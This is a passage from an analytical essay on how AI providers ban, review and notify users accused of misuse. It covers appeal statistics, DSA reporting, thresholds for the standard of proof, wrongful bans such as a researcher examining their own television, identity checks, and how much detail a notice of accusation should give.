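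| 10.6%, the same as among appellants | 1.2 million | 10.6% |

The published data are compatible with every row. If reviewers also rejected as many innocent appellants as they reinstated, the figure in each row would rise by 42,000 people. The true rate could exceed even 10.6%, since innocent users may be less likely to appeal, or more likely to lose, than expected.

The ban totals also combine very different accusations. In August 2025 Anthropic described the bans as enforcement of its Usage Policy. By January 2026 it had added its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which restricts access by location, to that description. It did not say whether it had started counting more kinds of ban or had only described the same ones more fully. The newer totals may include users in unsupported countries or who paid with a stolen card, as well as people accused of building malware.

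This mixture could hide a high error rate for a particular kind of ban. Suppose that 10 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts were fakes created in bulk, and that Anthropic was right about all of them. All 42,000 overturns would then come from the other 1.4 million bans, and Anthropic would have reversed 3% of those. That is about eight times the overall rate, and it still leaves out innocent people who did not appeal.

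### Reversals and reported accuracy on social media

Social media platforms reverse a much larger share of the decisions that users appeal. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested through internal complaint systems since the DSA took effect. In the first half of 2025, 99% of all moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions rather than the law.

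Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the figures that the largest services filed for the second half of 2025. Services that disclosed outcomes fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints, but rates varied widely around this average.

| Service | Share of complaints reversed |
|---|---|
| SHEIN | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 46.2% |
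| Snapchat | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 9.6% |

A platform's reversal rate depends on who complains as well as on how often the platform errs, so YouTube is not necessarily five times as accurate as TikTok. In the same half-year, YouTube suspended about 1.5 million users for making manifestly unfounded complaints. If many of the complaints it receives are unfounded, it could have a low reversal rate and still wrongly remove many videos. Online shops may have high reversal rates partly because they restore products they were right to remove once the seller corrects the listing or supplies a missing document. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose their outcomes.

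Anthropic's 10.6% is close to YouTube's rate, but this is weak evidence about which company makes more mistakes. Anthropic's figure covers closed accounts, many of which may be fakes, while most social media decisions concern a single post or product. Platforms also don't reverse all of their own errors. In the first half of 2025, independent dispute settlement bodies overturned 52% of the Facebook, Instagram and TikTok decisions in the cases they closed, though those cases were an even more selective sample.

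#### Why reported accuracy can mislead

The largest platforms must also report how accurate their automated moderation is. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected these figures for the second half of 2025. Platforms report three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, including decisions to leave something alone.
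- Precision is the share of flagged items that really break the rules, so the wrongful share is 100% minus precision.
- Recall is the share of all rule-breaking items that the system catches.

Accuracy is an almost useless measure when misuse is rare. In the example of 100 million accounts, a detector that never flagged anybody would be 99.9% accurate. YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% for its moderation of users' content, but a recall of only 0.15%. Taken literally, that recall means its automated system missed nearly every violation. Its precision of 86.4% means that about 14% of the items it flagged were not violations. Facebook rounded its accuracy to 100% while reporting that it caught 52% of violations.

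Precision is more useful to someone worried about wrongful bans, but outsiders can't easily check it. TikTok reported a precision of 97.6%, which implies that 2.4% of its automated flags were wrong. By Maynard's figures, TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok reported taking 259 million actions on its own initiative under its terms and conditions. The reversals equal about 2.8% of those actions, not counting wrongful decisions that nobody contested.

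The two figures do not strictly contradict each other, because some complaints concern decisions made by people, and a reversal may reflect new information rather than an error. Still, if precision is 97.6%, surprisingly few of the decisions that users never complained about can have been wrong. The number of decisions is also uncertain, since TikTok sent records of only 169 million such actions to the EU's public database.

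#### What OpenAI and Anthropic report under the DSA

AI providers file reports under the same law. OpenAI's report for 2024 included a section on "indicators of accuracy and possible rate of error", but gave no error rate for account closures. OpenAI said that trained staff typically reviewed violations that could lead to closure, and that internal experts regularly checked the staff's work. It also reported that a new model for moderating customised GPTs automatically scored 42% better than the old one on an internal test, but it did not give the old model's score, so readers cannot tell how many mistakes remain.

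OpenAI published its 2025 data in the EU's standard spreadsheets. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company records warnings as suspensions of service and may count several actions against one piece of content. Both practices could easily mislead a reader. For example, dividing complaints by suspensions would include many users who never lost access, which could make complaints look rarer than they are among people who were locked out.

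Anthropic also put its DSA figures in a separate spreadsheet and said that the EU's detailed format is "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai". The figures cover only part of Claude.ai, so they cannot simply replace the company's worldwide count of bans and appeals.

OpenAI's main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, gives no headline figures for bans, appeals or overturns. It does give them for government requests and child safety reports, including 126,597 reports to the US clearing house in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's data are hard to interpret, but they at least show that something changed in 2026.

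### Suspensions caused by system faults

A provider can also wrongly suspend people without misjudging anything they wrote. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI began investigating problems with logging in to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. About two hours after its first status update, OpenAI said that an issue had caused "some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) preserves the updates.

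Within another hour, OpenAI declared the affected services fully recovered. Five hours later, it was still finding more users it had wrongly suspended and sorting out their subscriptions and credits. It closed the incident the next morning, 16 hours and 50 minutes after the incident started. OpenAI never gave the number of users or the cause in its updates.

OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) records another fault three weeks later, in which the company mistakenly cancelled some subscriptions and took about ten hours to fix the problem. These users lost what they had paid for, although OpenAI had not accused them of misuse.

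The usual statistics can miss a software bug that wrongly closes many accounts at once. Testing a classifier on recorded conversations would not reveal a bug in the software that closes accounts. If the provider restores everyone at once, the mistakes may not appear among successful appeals. An annual error rate could look low even if thousands of people wrongly lost access on the same day.

Suspensions caused by a software fault also need a different kind of review. Users can't refute an accusation that has nothing to do with their conduct, and searching their chats for a violation won't reveal the fault. A sudden rise in appeals is better evidence of one. If many users with no earlier warnings lose their accounts within an hour, the provider should stop automatic suspensions and check its own software before asking each user for an explanation.

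### How a provider could measure its errors

Appeals can't give the error rate because the appellants choose themselves. The solution is for the provider to choose cases at random and have people decide them again without knowing the first result. It could do this in four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of bans for each kind of accusation, and a random sample of flags that reviewers cleared.
2. Remove the original decision and the classifier's score from each file, then mix the files together.
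3. Have two people from outside the enforcement team decide each case separately, with a third settling disagreements.
4. Weight the results by how many bans and cleared flags there were of each kind.

Reviewers who know that a colleague has banned a user may be inclined to agree. Including cleared flags among the cases they review prevents them from guessing the original decision, and also shows how often the provider wrongly cleared someone who had broken the rules. Fraud, hacking, location and other grounds need separate samples because a high error rate in a difficult category could otherwise be hidden among millions of easy cases.

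The work would take only about 1,000 hours, or six months of one person's time, if two people each spent 15 minutes on every case in a sample of 1,000 bans and 1,000 cleared flags. If 50 of the 1,000 randomly sampled bans proved to be wrong, the provider could be 95% confident that the true rate was between about 3.6% and 6.4%. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the sample size and hardly at all on whether the company has banned one million accounts or 11 million.

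Measuring very rare errors requires a larger sample. If reviewers found no mistakes in 1,000 bans, the true error rate could still be about 0.3%, which across 11.4 million bans would mean about 34,000 people wrongly banned. Providers should therefore take larger samples for accusations that are exceptionally harmful when false, such as child exploitation.

OpenAI's report for 2024 says that human raters periodically check the output of its automated systems. Having reviewers recheck a random sample of final bans, without seeing the first decision, would be a modest extension of that practice. Whether the law should require companies to publish the results is a separate question.

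A sample of bans and cleared flags cannot measure misuse that nobody flagged. OpenAI, for example, banned the account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but missed that person's second account. Providers can test for such misses by creating accounts that imitate known kinds of misuse and counting how many the system catches. This is better than reading unflagged accounts at random. In the example of 100 million accounts, only about one unflagged user in 10,000 is a misuser, so reviewers who sampled 1,000 would read many innocent people's private chats and probably find no misusers.

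Reviewers may also lack a crucial fact, such as that a user whose chat looks like hacking had written permission for the test. The provider could therefore ask a random half of the banned users in its sample for an explanation before the second review, and check any documents they send. If reviewers reversed 3% of the bans without an explanation and 8% with one, and the additional reversals held up when checked, a hearing would correct about five more wrongful bans for every 100 bans. The provider could use this figure in the *Mathews* test, where it now has to guess how much a hearing would reduce error.

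## Investigation and the standard of proof

After a user's activity is flagged, someone has to work out what the user was doing and decide whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. Investigators can often reconstruct the activity in detail, but they have much more trouble establishing the facts that would make it misuse.

### What a provider can and cannot know

A provider has the user's prompts and uploaded files, the model's answers, payment details, approximate locations and links between accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how investigators combine such clues. In one case, users drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. The investigators thought these users were in mainland China because they wrote prompts in the simplified characters typical of the mainland, mostly worked mainland business hours, and connected through VPNs,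 which disguise a user's location. These clues are weaker than they look, because somebody who had moved from the mainland to Hong Kong would probably still write in simplified characters, and both places are in the same time zone.

Users sometimes supply better evidence themselves. In a romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, a few users described themselves as scam workers, and one request for tax advice gave the user's occupation as "scammer". Facts from outside the account can be just as useful. When another group posed as lawyers, OpenAI found no sign that their firms were licensed to practise, and some of the street addresses did not seem to exist. OpenAI still could not verify how much money either group had taken, because its main source was what the scammers had typed.

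Chat logs alone rarely establish identity, intent or authorisation. The account holder may not have written the message, as jungwuk claimed about the translation tool on their Minecraft server. Intent is even harder to establish. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone fixing the code or someone planning to exploit it. OpenAI defines cyber abuse to include dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorisation, or beyond what the owner authorised.

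### How sure the provider should be

Since certainty is rarely available, the provider has to decide how much doubt to accept. Let *p* be the probability, on all the evidence, that the user is a misuser. Let *W* be the cost of acting against an innocent user and *M* the cost of failing to act against a real misuser. Acting has an expected cost of *(1 − p)W*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pM*. The provider should therefore act when *pM > (1 − p)W*, which is the same as

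*p > W ÷ (W + M)*

If missing a misuser and acting against an innocent user are equally harmful, the threshold for acting is a 50% probability of misuse. If missing a misuser is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 1%, and the provider should act even though 99 out of 100 people at that threshold would be innocent.

The standard of proof depends on whose losses the provider counts. Suppose a missed fraudster costs the provider $1,980 in refunds and legal fees, while a wrongful ban costs the provider a $20 subscription and the innocent user $1,960 in lost work. A provider that counted only its own losses would ban a user once the chance that they were a fraudster reached 1%. If it also counted the user's loss, it would wait until that chance reached 50%.

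*M* should also include only the harm that the action would prevent. If nine out of ten banned fraudsters opened another account, a ban would prevent a tenth of the harm. With the original 99-to-1 ratio, the threshold would then rise from 1% to about 9%.

#### Why a temporary restriction needs less evidence

An interim measure (a temporary restriction during an investigation) has a lower *W* because the provider can undo it. Suppose a provider flags a developer who may be a criminal hacker. It can do nothing, pause its help with security work for three days while it investigates, or ban the developer permanently. A wrongful pause costs the developer $50 and a wrongful ban costs $5,000. A real hacker would do $1,500 of damage if the provider did nothing, $550 after a pause (since the investigation might clear them by mistake) and none after a ban. The table gives the expected cost of each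 option.

| Probability of misuse | Do nothing | Pause and investigate | Ban permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $30 | $60 | $4,900 |
| 10% | $150 | $100 | $4,500 |
| 80% | $1,200 | $450 | $1,000 |
| 95% | $1,425 | $525 | $250 |

With these numbers, a pause is the best option whenever the probability is between 5% and 90%. At 80%, a provider might defend a ban because it is better than doing nothing, but a pause is better than either. Evidence strong enough to justify a pause may therefore be far too weak to justify a ban.

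Pausing an account does little harm only if the pause ends. Locking an innocent user out for months while nobody reviews the case does about as much harm as a ban, so it needs equally strong evidence.

In the earlier pathogen example, *M* is so large that even a faint suspicion can justify a pause. The same suspicion does not justify a permanent ban, because the pause has already removed most of the immediate danger. If doubts about a biologist remain after the investigation, the provider can keep blocking dangerous biology requests and leave the rest of the account open.

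### Which legal standard fits which action

Courts face the same problem, but they use a few broad standards instead of calculating a threshold for each case. US police may briefly stop a person on *reasonable suspicion*, which requires specific facts rather than a hunch. In most civil cases, a party has to show that its claim is more likely true than not, a standard known as the *balance of probabilities*. *Clear and convincing evidence* has to make the claim highly probable. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court required this stronger evidence before a state could confine someone indefinitely in a psychiatric hospital, reasoning that the individual had much more to lose from a mistake than the state did.

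Providers could adapt these standards as follows:

| Action | Standard of proof |
|---|---|
| Blocking one answer | None beyond the classifier's score, because the block accuses nobody |
| Pausing access briefly or asking for an explanation | Reasonable suspicion |
| Recording a warning or restricting access for a fixed period | Balance of probabilities |
| Banning permanently | Clear and convincing evidence |

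Police referrals raise separate questions because they can expose a user to arrest.

A high standard of proof need not make bans slow, because it concerns the strength of the evidence. If one person has opened 500 accounts with stolen cards, the payment records may provide clear and convincing evidence within minutes, while a long investigation in another case may still turn up very little.

A provider should apply the standard of proof to every fact the rule requires. In a case of alleged unauthorised hacking, strong evidence of hacking can't make up for weak evidence that it was unauthorised. The provider may fairly ask the user for a client's written permission, but a failure to reply is weak evidence, because the user may not have seen the request.

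### Whether anyone can estimate intent

A critic could object that nobody can put a meaningful probability on what a stranger intends. Probability estimates are *calibrated* if, for example, about 80% of the cases given an 80% chance of misuse are in fact misuse. Weather forecasters can check their calibration against the next day's rain, but a provider rarely learns what a banned user meant to do.

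Human judgments are an unreliable substitute. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people agreed only moderately about the harmfulness and intent of subtly toxic statements. It also reviews research on older language models, which found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat labelled too much text as abusive, while Flan-T5 and OPT-IML labelled too little. Newer models may judge better, but a provider still can't assume that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of misuse.

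The critic is right about precise figures, but reviewers seldom need them to decide. In the hacking example, a reviewer who could not tell a 30% chance from a 70% chance would still correctly choose the pause. Providers can also check their estimates in cases where the truth comes out, such as when a client confirms that it hired the tester. Refusing to estimate would not avoid the problem, because any provider that bans people already uses some threshold, even an unwritten one.

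The objection is stronger against permanent bans that depend entirely on intent. In *Addington*, the Court declined to require proof beyond reasonable doubt partly because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never meet that standard. An AI provider has less reason to relax its standard, since it can refuse particular kinds of help without excluding the person. If the evidence of intent remains ambiguous, the provider should restrict the account rather than close it.

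### A ban for examining a television

In October 2026, a security researcher who posts on X as log4j published an analysis of their own Samsung television. They had used OpenAI's Codex for *reverse engineering*, or working out how a program functions from the finished software. Two days later, log4j wrote that OpenAI had banned them for "Cyber Abuse" and that they had lost about $500 in credit. They said they had only examined their own device and had never used OpenAI to find or exploit vulnerabilities.

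OpenAI restored log4j's account 11 days after banning it, according to *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. On 3 November, log4j posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account. The email did not explain the mistake.

A week earlier, OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni had written publicly that such blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries", and that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex (quoted in Koebler, 2026, *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*). His explanation fits OpenAI's apology better than Koebler's own view, which is that AI companies are protecting device manufacturers from customers who want to remove advertising or revive abandoned products.

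Other users reported similar treatment. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) describes a user who said they had lost a four-year-old account and a developer who received a "Cyber Abuse" warning after a security review of their own code. OpenAI had not said how many accounts were affected.

The evidence OpenAI probably had could have justified a short pause at most. The prompts would have shown somebody taking apart a television's software, which a criminal looking for a way into other people's televisions might also do. A receipt or a photograph of the set could have shown that log4j owned it. That would have largely settled whether the work was authorised, but not what log4j intended, since a criminal could also own the television. OpenAI would have needed more evidence for a permanent ban, such as an attempt to break into a device on somebody else's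 network.

If Gogineni is right, however, the mistake was partly about the rule. A reviewer who wrongly believed that OpenAI prohibited reverse engineering would have upheld the ban even if they understood the project perfectly. OpenAI's own guidance could encourage this confusion, because its overview of a programme for verified security professionals lists reverse engineering under "authorized offensive testing". Readers could easily infer that other users may not do it.

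### What human review must involve

No published information shows whether a person reviewed log4j's case before the ban. OpenAI says its reviewers generally consider the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time, because automated systems can miss intent and nuance. That is the right material, but a reviewer who has all of it can still defer to the automated system.

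Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) quotes a message that Anthropic reportedly sent to a user in Georgia. According to the message, automated systems had detected many signals of a violation, and Anthropic's team had reviewed them "to confirm the system's findings". Nobody has independently authenticated the message. If the quoted wording reflects reviewers' instructions, they are being asked to find support for a conclusion when they should be deciding whether it is true.

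A reviewer who usually trusts the flag adds very little evidence. In the earlier example of 100 million accounts, careful review raised the share of misusers among flagged users from 47% to 89%. Suppose instead that reviewers confirmed the flag for 95% of misusers and 80% of innocent people. Only 52% of the users they confirmed would be misusers, even though the provider could truthfully tell all of them that a person had reviewed their case.

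Language models may make deference harder to avoid. In a survey, Kath and colleagues describe how models can summarise long evidence for reviewers and draft explanations of the decision. This saves time, but a summary might leave out the one line in which the user says that the television is theirs. A reviewer who reads only a model's explanation could also miss real abuse. In one experiment the survey covers, models often softened or removed toxic expressions when they explained a text.

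Before a permanent ban, the reviewer should:

- read the original messages and enough of the conversation to understand them
- check each fact that the rule requires, including authorisation where it matters
- consider any explanation from the user
- reach a provisional view before seeing the classifier's score or a model's summary
- have the time and authority to clear the user

To test whether reviewers defer to the classifier, a provider can give them some cases it knows are harmless, with falsely high scores attached. If reviewers confirm most of these cases as violations, their agreement with the classifier is little evidence that a user broke the rules.

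#### The privacy cost of a careful investigation

Better review means strangers read more private conversations. The detector in the earlier example flagged 189,900 people. If reviewers read 50 chats from each, they would read about 9.5 million, of which roughly 5 million would belong to innocent users. Some chats would contain the secrets of people who had never used the service, such as a lawyer's client. OpenAI says it limits its reviewers' access to user information and binds them to confidentiality, which makes leaks less likely but doesn't prevent the loss of privacy when an employee reads a chat.

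Reading more of a user's chats is worthwhile only if it could change the decision. When the evidence already makes a ban clearly right or clearly wrong, searching a year of chats would invade the user's privacy for no benefit. In uncertain cases, reviewers should start with the flagged conversation and then ask the user about it, unless alerting them would be dangerous. Asking intrudes much less than searching the whole account, and the user could still agree to a wider search if they thought it would clear them.

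### Verifying users before a dispute arises

Providers can resolve some doubts in advance by verifying people who do dual-use work. OpenAI's programme for security professionals, Daybreak, has two tiers. Approved users of the lower tier, Blue, get fewer refusals on some models for defensive work such as analysing malware. Individuals who apply for Blue need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. The higher tier, Red, covers penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break into a system with the owner's permission. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, and the company aims to answer applications within seven business days.

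Verification changes how likely a flag is to be right. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of misusers and wrongly flags 5% of innocent security workers. If one in 20 unverified users doing security work is a misuser, a flag on an unverified user has a 49% chance of being right. If only one in 1,000 verified users is a misuser, a flag on a verified user has less than a 2% chance of being right. Approved users can also get mistakes corrected more directly. In an email about its programme, Anthropic (2026) invited them to report suspected false positives through a form and promised that its team would review the block in question.

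But these programmes are poorly suited to the people who may need them most. OpenAI reserves Daybreak Red for organisations, so a freelancer who tests clients' websites normally cannot apply. Anthropic likewise offers individuals only its Defense tier. It requires separate approval for security work on customers' systems, and only an administrator of an approved organisation can apply for that. Someone who wants to remove advertising from their television may not count as a security professional.

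A user's failure to get verified should not count against them. Anthropic may turn down an organisation because of the legal environment in its country or because it mainly serves military customers, and neither is evidence of misuse. Approval doesn't prove innocence either, since a verified tester could still attack a system without the owner's permission.

Verification also reduces participants' privacy. Anthropic requires them to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse, except for some organisations that already have an exemption. It also requires human review of automated flags by default. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock does not yet support such review, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to customers with an exemption.

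#### Identity checks and Russian passports

Anthropic also checks the identity of some ordinary users. Business Today (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying this applied to a small number of cases with signs of "potentially fraudulent or abusive behaviour". However, ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* points out that the company's help page also mentions "routine platform integrity checks" and is vague about what triggers them. Users submit a government document, and sometimes a live selfie, through a company called Persona, which stores the images. Anthropic can look at them during an appeal.

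An identity check can reveal that a user is under 18, but not what they intended to do with an answer. The results can also be misleading. Tech Times UK describes a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. The user said that Anthropic took a subscription payment and, two days later, suspended their account immediately after they submitted their Russian passport. People in Georgia and Armenia with Russian documents reported similar experiences.

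Nobody has shown that nationality caused these suspensions, and Anthropic's published guidance does not list Russian citizenship as a reason for one. Other explanations are possible. Anthropic says it may ban people for creating an account from an unsupported location, which could affect somebody who signed up in Russia and then emigrated. Some users may also have been suspended because of their employer. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that Anthropic has prohibited access for employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad, since 2025.

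If Anthropic did infer location from the passport, the inference was weak. A passport proves citizenship, but a visa, a local bank card and months of connections from New Zealand would be much better evidence of where somebody lives. The case is different for users inside Russia, who began reporting blocked accounts on 1 October, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). Anthropic does not offer Claude there, so reliable evidence of their location would be enough to prove a breach.

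Dishonest users can also pay to pass the check. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026), citing the Telegram channel Baza, reported that sellers in Russia were verifying Claude accounts with documents belonging to citizens of other former Soviet countries. If that is true, a Russian emigrant who honestly submits their own passport may lose their account even though someone in Moscow can keep one by paying for another person's identity. When a passport raises doubts about location, Anthropic should ask for proof of residence before closing the account.

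## Telling users what they are accused of

A wrongly banned user may have a receipt or a client's permission that would settle the case, but won't know to send it unless the provider explains what it thinks they did. *Notice* is the part of due process that tells them. It has four parts:

- **Measure:** what the provider did to the account, and for how long
- **Rule:** which prohibition it believes the user broke
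- **Conduct:** which messages, files or payments broke the rule, and when
- **Detection:** how the provider found out

The dispute is mostly about whether to tell users what conduct was flagged and how it was detected. Locked-out users soon find out that they have lost access, and naming a published rule reveals nothing new. But users need to know what conduct they are accused of to contest the facts, and attackers would like to know that too, along with how it was detected.

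Sometimes a provider hides even the fact that it has acted against a user. On social media, "shadowbanning" means restricting someone's posts without telling them. According to *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, many people suspect that users often only imagine they have been shadowbanned. Because the practice is secret, that suspicion is hard to confirm or rule out. Similarly, an AI user who starts getting worse answers may not know whether the provider has restricted the account or the model has done badly.

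### What providers put in their notices

NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes the notice that Anthropic sent to Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm whose access it later restored. Anthropic wrote that its automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" that violated its Usage Policy, that its team had reviewed them, and that it had revoked access. Belo learned that it had lost access and a little about how Anthropic detected the alleged violations, but not which rule it was accused of breaking or what anyone had done to break it. The wording closely matches the unauthenticated message to a user in Georgia, which suggests that Anthropic uses a template.

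OpenAI seems to name the rule more precisely. The developer jungwuk knew that the accusation was child exploitation, and log4j, who had examined their own television, knew that it was "Cyber Abuse". Neither reported learning which message had caused the ban. OpenAI's general policy does not commit the company to giving details or reasons. It says only that OpenAI "may notify you with details and reasons for our decision" after an enforcement action.

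Users nevertheless have to respond in detail. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* tells them to adjust their usage after a warning and to include any relevant context if they appeal. The common reasons it lists for a warning range from sexual content involving minors to shared API keys and "abnormal usage patterns". A user who received only this list would have to guess what to adjust.

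Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. This helps users search their own chats for the problem, but somebody who has used Claude every day for two years may have thousands of messages to search and no date to start from.

### What Article 17 of the DSA requires

EU law is much more demanding. Under Article 17 of the DSA, in the text published by the Council of the EU, a hosting service that suspends or closes an account over a user's content must send a statement of reasons no later than the day the restriction starts. It must include:

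- the restriction and, where relevant, its duration and territorial scope
- the facts and circumstances the provider relied on
- whether the provider used automated means to find the content or make the decision
- the legal or contractual ground, and why the content breaches it
- how the user can contest the decision

The law requires providers to disclose the measure they took, the rule they applied and the conduct at issue, but very little about how they detected that conduct. A provider has to disclose that it used software, but not which classifier it used or what score triggered the flag.

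Article 17 does not apply if the provider has no electronic contact details for the user, if an authority ordered the action, or if the material is "deceptive high-volume commercial content". The law's preamble gives bots and fake accounts as examples of the last exception. A fraud ring that mass-produces advertisements might fall within it, but a covert political campaign probably would not, because its content isn't commercial.

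The law has no general exception for information that might help attackers. Providers can argue that it allows them to withhold such information indirectly, since a statement need only be as precise as is "reasonably possible under the given circumstances". But the statement must also allow the user to contest the decision effectively, and it is hard to see how the notice to Belo could have done that.

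Article 17 covers only restrictions imposed because of information the user provided, so it may not apply to a ban for living in an unsupported country or paying with a stolen card. It is also unclear how much of a private chatbot the DSA covers.

Social media platforms, which the DSA clearly covers, often explain little. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that the law doesn't set a benchmark for how precise a statement of reasons must be, and reports that most statements in the EU's public database merely cite a breach of the terms. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) found that platforms rarely fill in the field for a link to the rule they relied on. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) found that many such problems persist.

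A vague database entry doesn't prove that the user received a vague notice, because platforms must remove personal data from the entry before submitting it. But in a complaint about YouTube, the German civil rights organisation GFF argued that users often cannot tell why the company suspended them, and that it frequently fails to explain further when they ask.

### Whether details help attackers

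The case for withholding details depends on three premises:

1. A detailed notice teaches rule-breakers something new about what the provider can detect.
2. They will use it to avoid the next ban.
3. Innocent users gain little from the details.

The argument for withholding the reasons for a ban is fairly plausible for a fraud ring. A ring with 500 accounts would certainly use anything it learned, and few innocent people would lose out if the provider kept quiet. But the ring can already learn something from a silent ban by comparing the closed accounts with those still open.

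The ring could even work out which of an account's 1,000 messages caused the ban. It would send half of them from a new account, see whether the provider closed that account too, and keep halving the remaining messages. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, this would take ten rounds, and the ring would lose at most ten accounts. The method works only if a single message caused the ban and the provider reacts quickly and consistently. Still, a ring with 500 accounts might lose ten of them to learn what the provider kept secret, while an innocent user has one account and may break the rules by opening another.

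A state-linked group would also study a notice carefully. If OpenAI had told the users posing as a Hong Kong consultancy that their simplified characters and working hours gave them away, they could have changed both. But OpenAI published these clues in its own report. It could choose which clues to reveal and when, so this shows only that some clues are safe to publish. If the users had really been consultants who had moved from the mainland, they could have answered the accusation without knowing the clues, as long as they knew that OpenAI thought they were impersonating a firm.

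Suppose a provider bans a student who asked for a summary of a web page about nerve agents for a history essay. The student has no plan to evade enforcement and would benefit a lot from knowing the details of the accusation. Without those details, the student might never realise that the page, rather than their question, triggered the classifier.

Security researchers are a harder case because they may have the skill to exploit what they learn, but they also gain the most from a specific accusation. If OpenAI had told log4j that it was concerned about the television, log4j could have sent a photograph of it. But a criminal hacker who sent the same prompts would have received the same notice.

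Providers cannot avoid this problem by giving details only to innocent users, because the purpose of the notice is partly to find out who is innocent. They have to decide what to tell everyone in a similar position. Let *q* be the wrongful share among them, *G* the average benefit of a detail to an innocent user, and *H* the average harm from giving it to a guilty one. The provider should disclose the detail when

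*qG > (1 − q)H*

In the earlier example of 100 million accounts, 11% of the people still flagged after review were innocent. Suppose that telling users the date and the conversation is worth $200 to an innocent person and does $10 of harm when the recipient is guilty. The expected benefit per flagged user is $22 and the expected harm is $8.90, so the provider should disclose both details. If also revealing the classifier's score and threshold were worth another $20 to an innocent person but did $500 of harm when the recipient is guilty, the provider should keep those secret.

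The figures are invented, but describing a user's alleged conduct is still different from revealing how the provider detected it. An innocent person can usually explain a conversation without knowing how the provider found it. The formula also supports short notices for accounts created in bulk, where *q* is tiny. In weapons cases *H* may be enormous, so a provider might reasonably name the topic and the day but not the exact message.

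### Ways to disclose part of the evidence

For most bans, the provider can name the rule, the date and the conduct without identifying the detector. A notice to a freelancer might read: "On 4 March you asked for help finding security holes in a shop's website. Our rules require the owner's permission. Please send us proof of permission, or tell us if somebody else was using your account." This reveals little about the detector, and the freelancer can answer it in five minutes.

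The provider can usually point users to their own messages without breaching anyone's privacy, because users already have them. It should show the messages behind a login rather than email excerpts, which someone else may read. It can't send back an image of child abuse, but it can give the file name and upload time.

#### Delaying the notice

A provider investigating 40 linked accounts may want to find the ring's other 460 before alerting its members. Delaying notice makes sense while the users still have access and don't know they are under suspicion. Once the provider has locked them out, they know it has caught them, and withholding an explanation hides only the details.

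Banks offer the closest comparison. The US rule against telling customers about a suspicious activity report covers the report and anything that would reveal it, but not the underlying transactions. In the UK, bank staff can commit a crime if they tell a customer about a report and doing so is likely to harm an investigation. When a UK bank asks for consent to proceed with a suspicious transaction, the authorities have seven working days to refuse. If they refuse, they can hold up the transaction for another 31 days before they need a court to extend the delay.

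AI providers could adopt the time limit, but they have a weaker case for secrecy than banks do, because a bank stays silent after reporting its suspicion to a public authority that can investigate. When an AI provider bans someone without telling the police, often nobody outside the company examines the case. A provider should therefore set an end date for each delay in telling a user and require someone outside the investigation to approve any extension.

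#### Letting an advocate see the secret evidence

Occasionally, the provider can't describe the conduct without exposing a source, such as an informant inside a criminal group. Courts face this problem in national security cases. *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009) concerned foreign nationals whom Britain had detained without trial as suspected terrorists after the September 11 attacks. The detainees saw only part of the evidence. Security-cleared lawyers called *special advocates* saw the rest and argued on the detainees' behalf, but generally could not discuss the case with them once they had seen it.

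The European Court of Human Rights accepted that special advocates could help to make up for secrecy, but held that detainees must know enough about the allegations to give their advocate useful instructions. Some detainees had received specific claims, such as meetings with named suspects at particular times and places, and the court found no breach in their cases. It found a breach in four others, including two in which Britain had told the detainees about money they had allegedly moved or raised but had not disclosed the evidence linking it to terrorism.

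If a provider lists the websites that a developer tested but doesn't explain why it thinks the tests were unauthorised, the developer will probably admit to the tests without mentioning that a client had permitted them. An independent advocate could check whether evidence that the provider keeps secret is reliable, but wouldn't know about the client's permission unless the developer knew to mention it.

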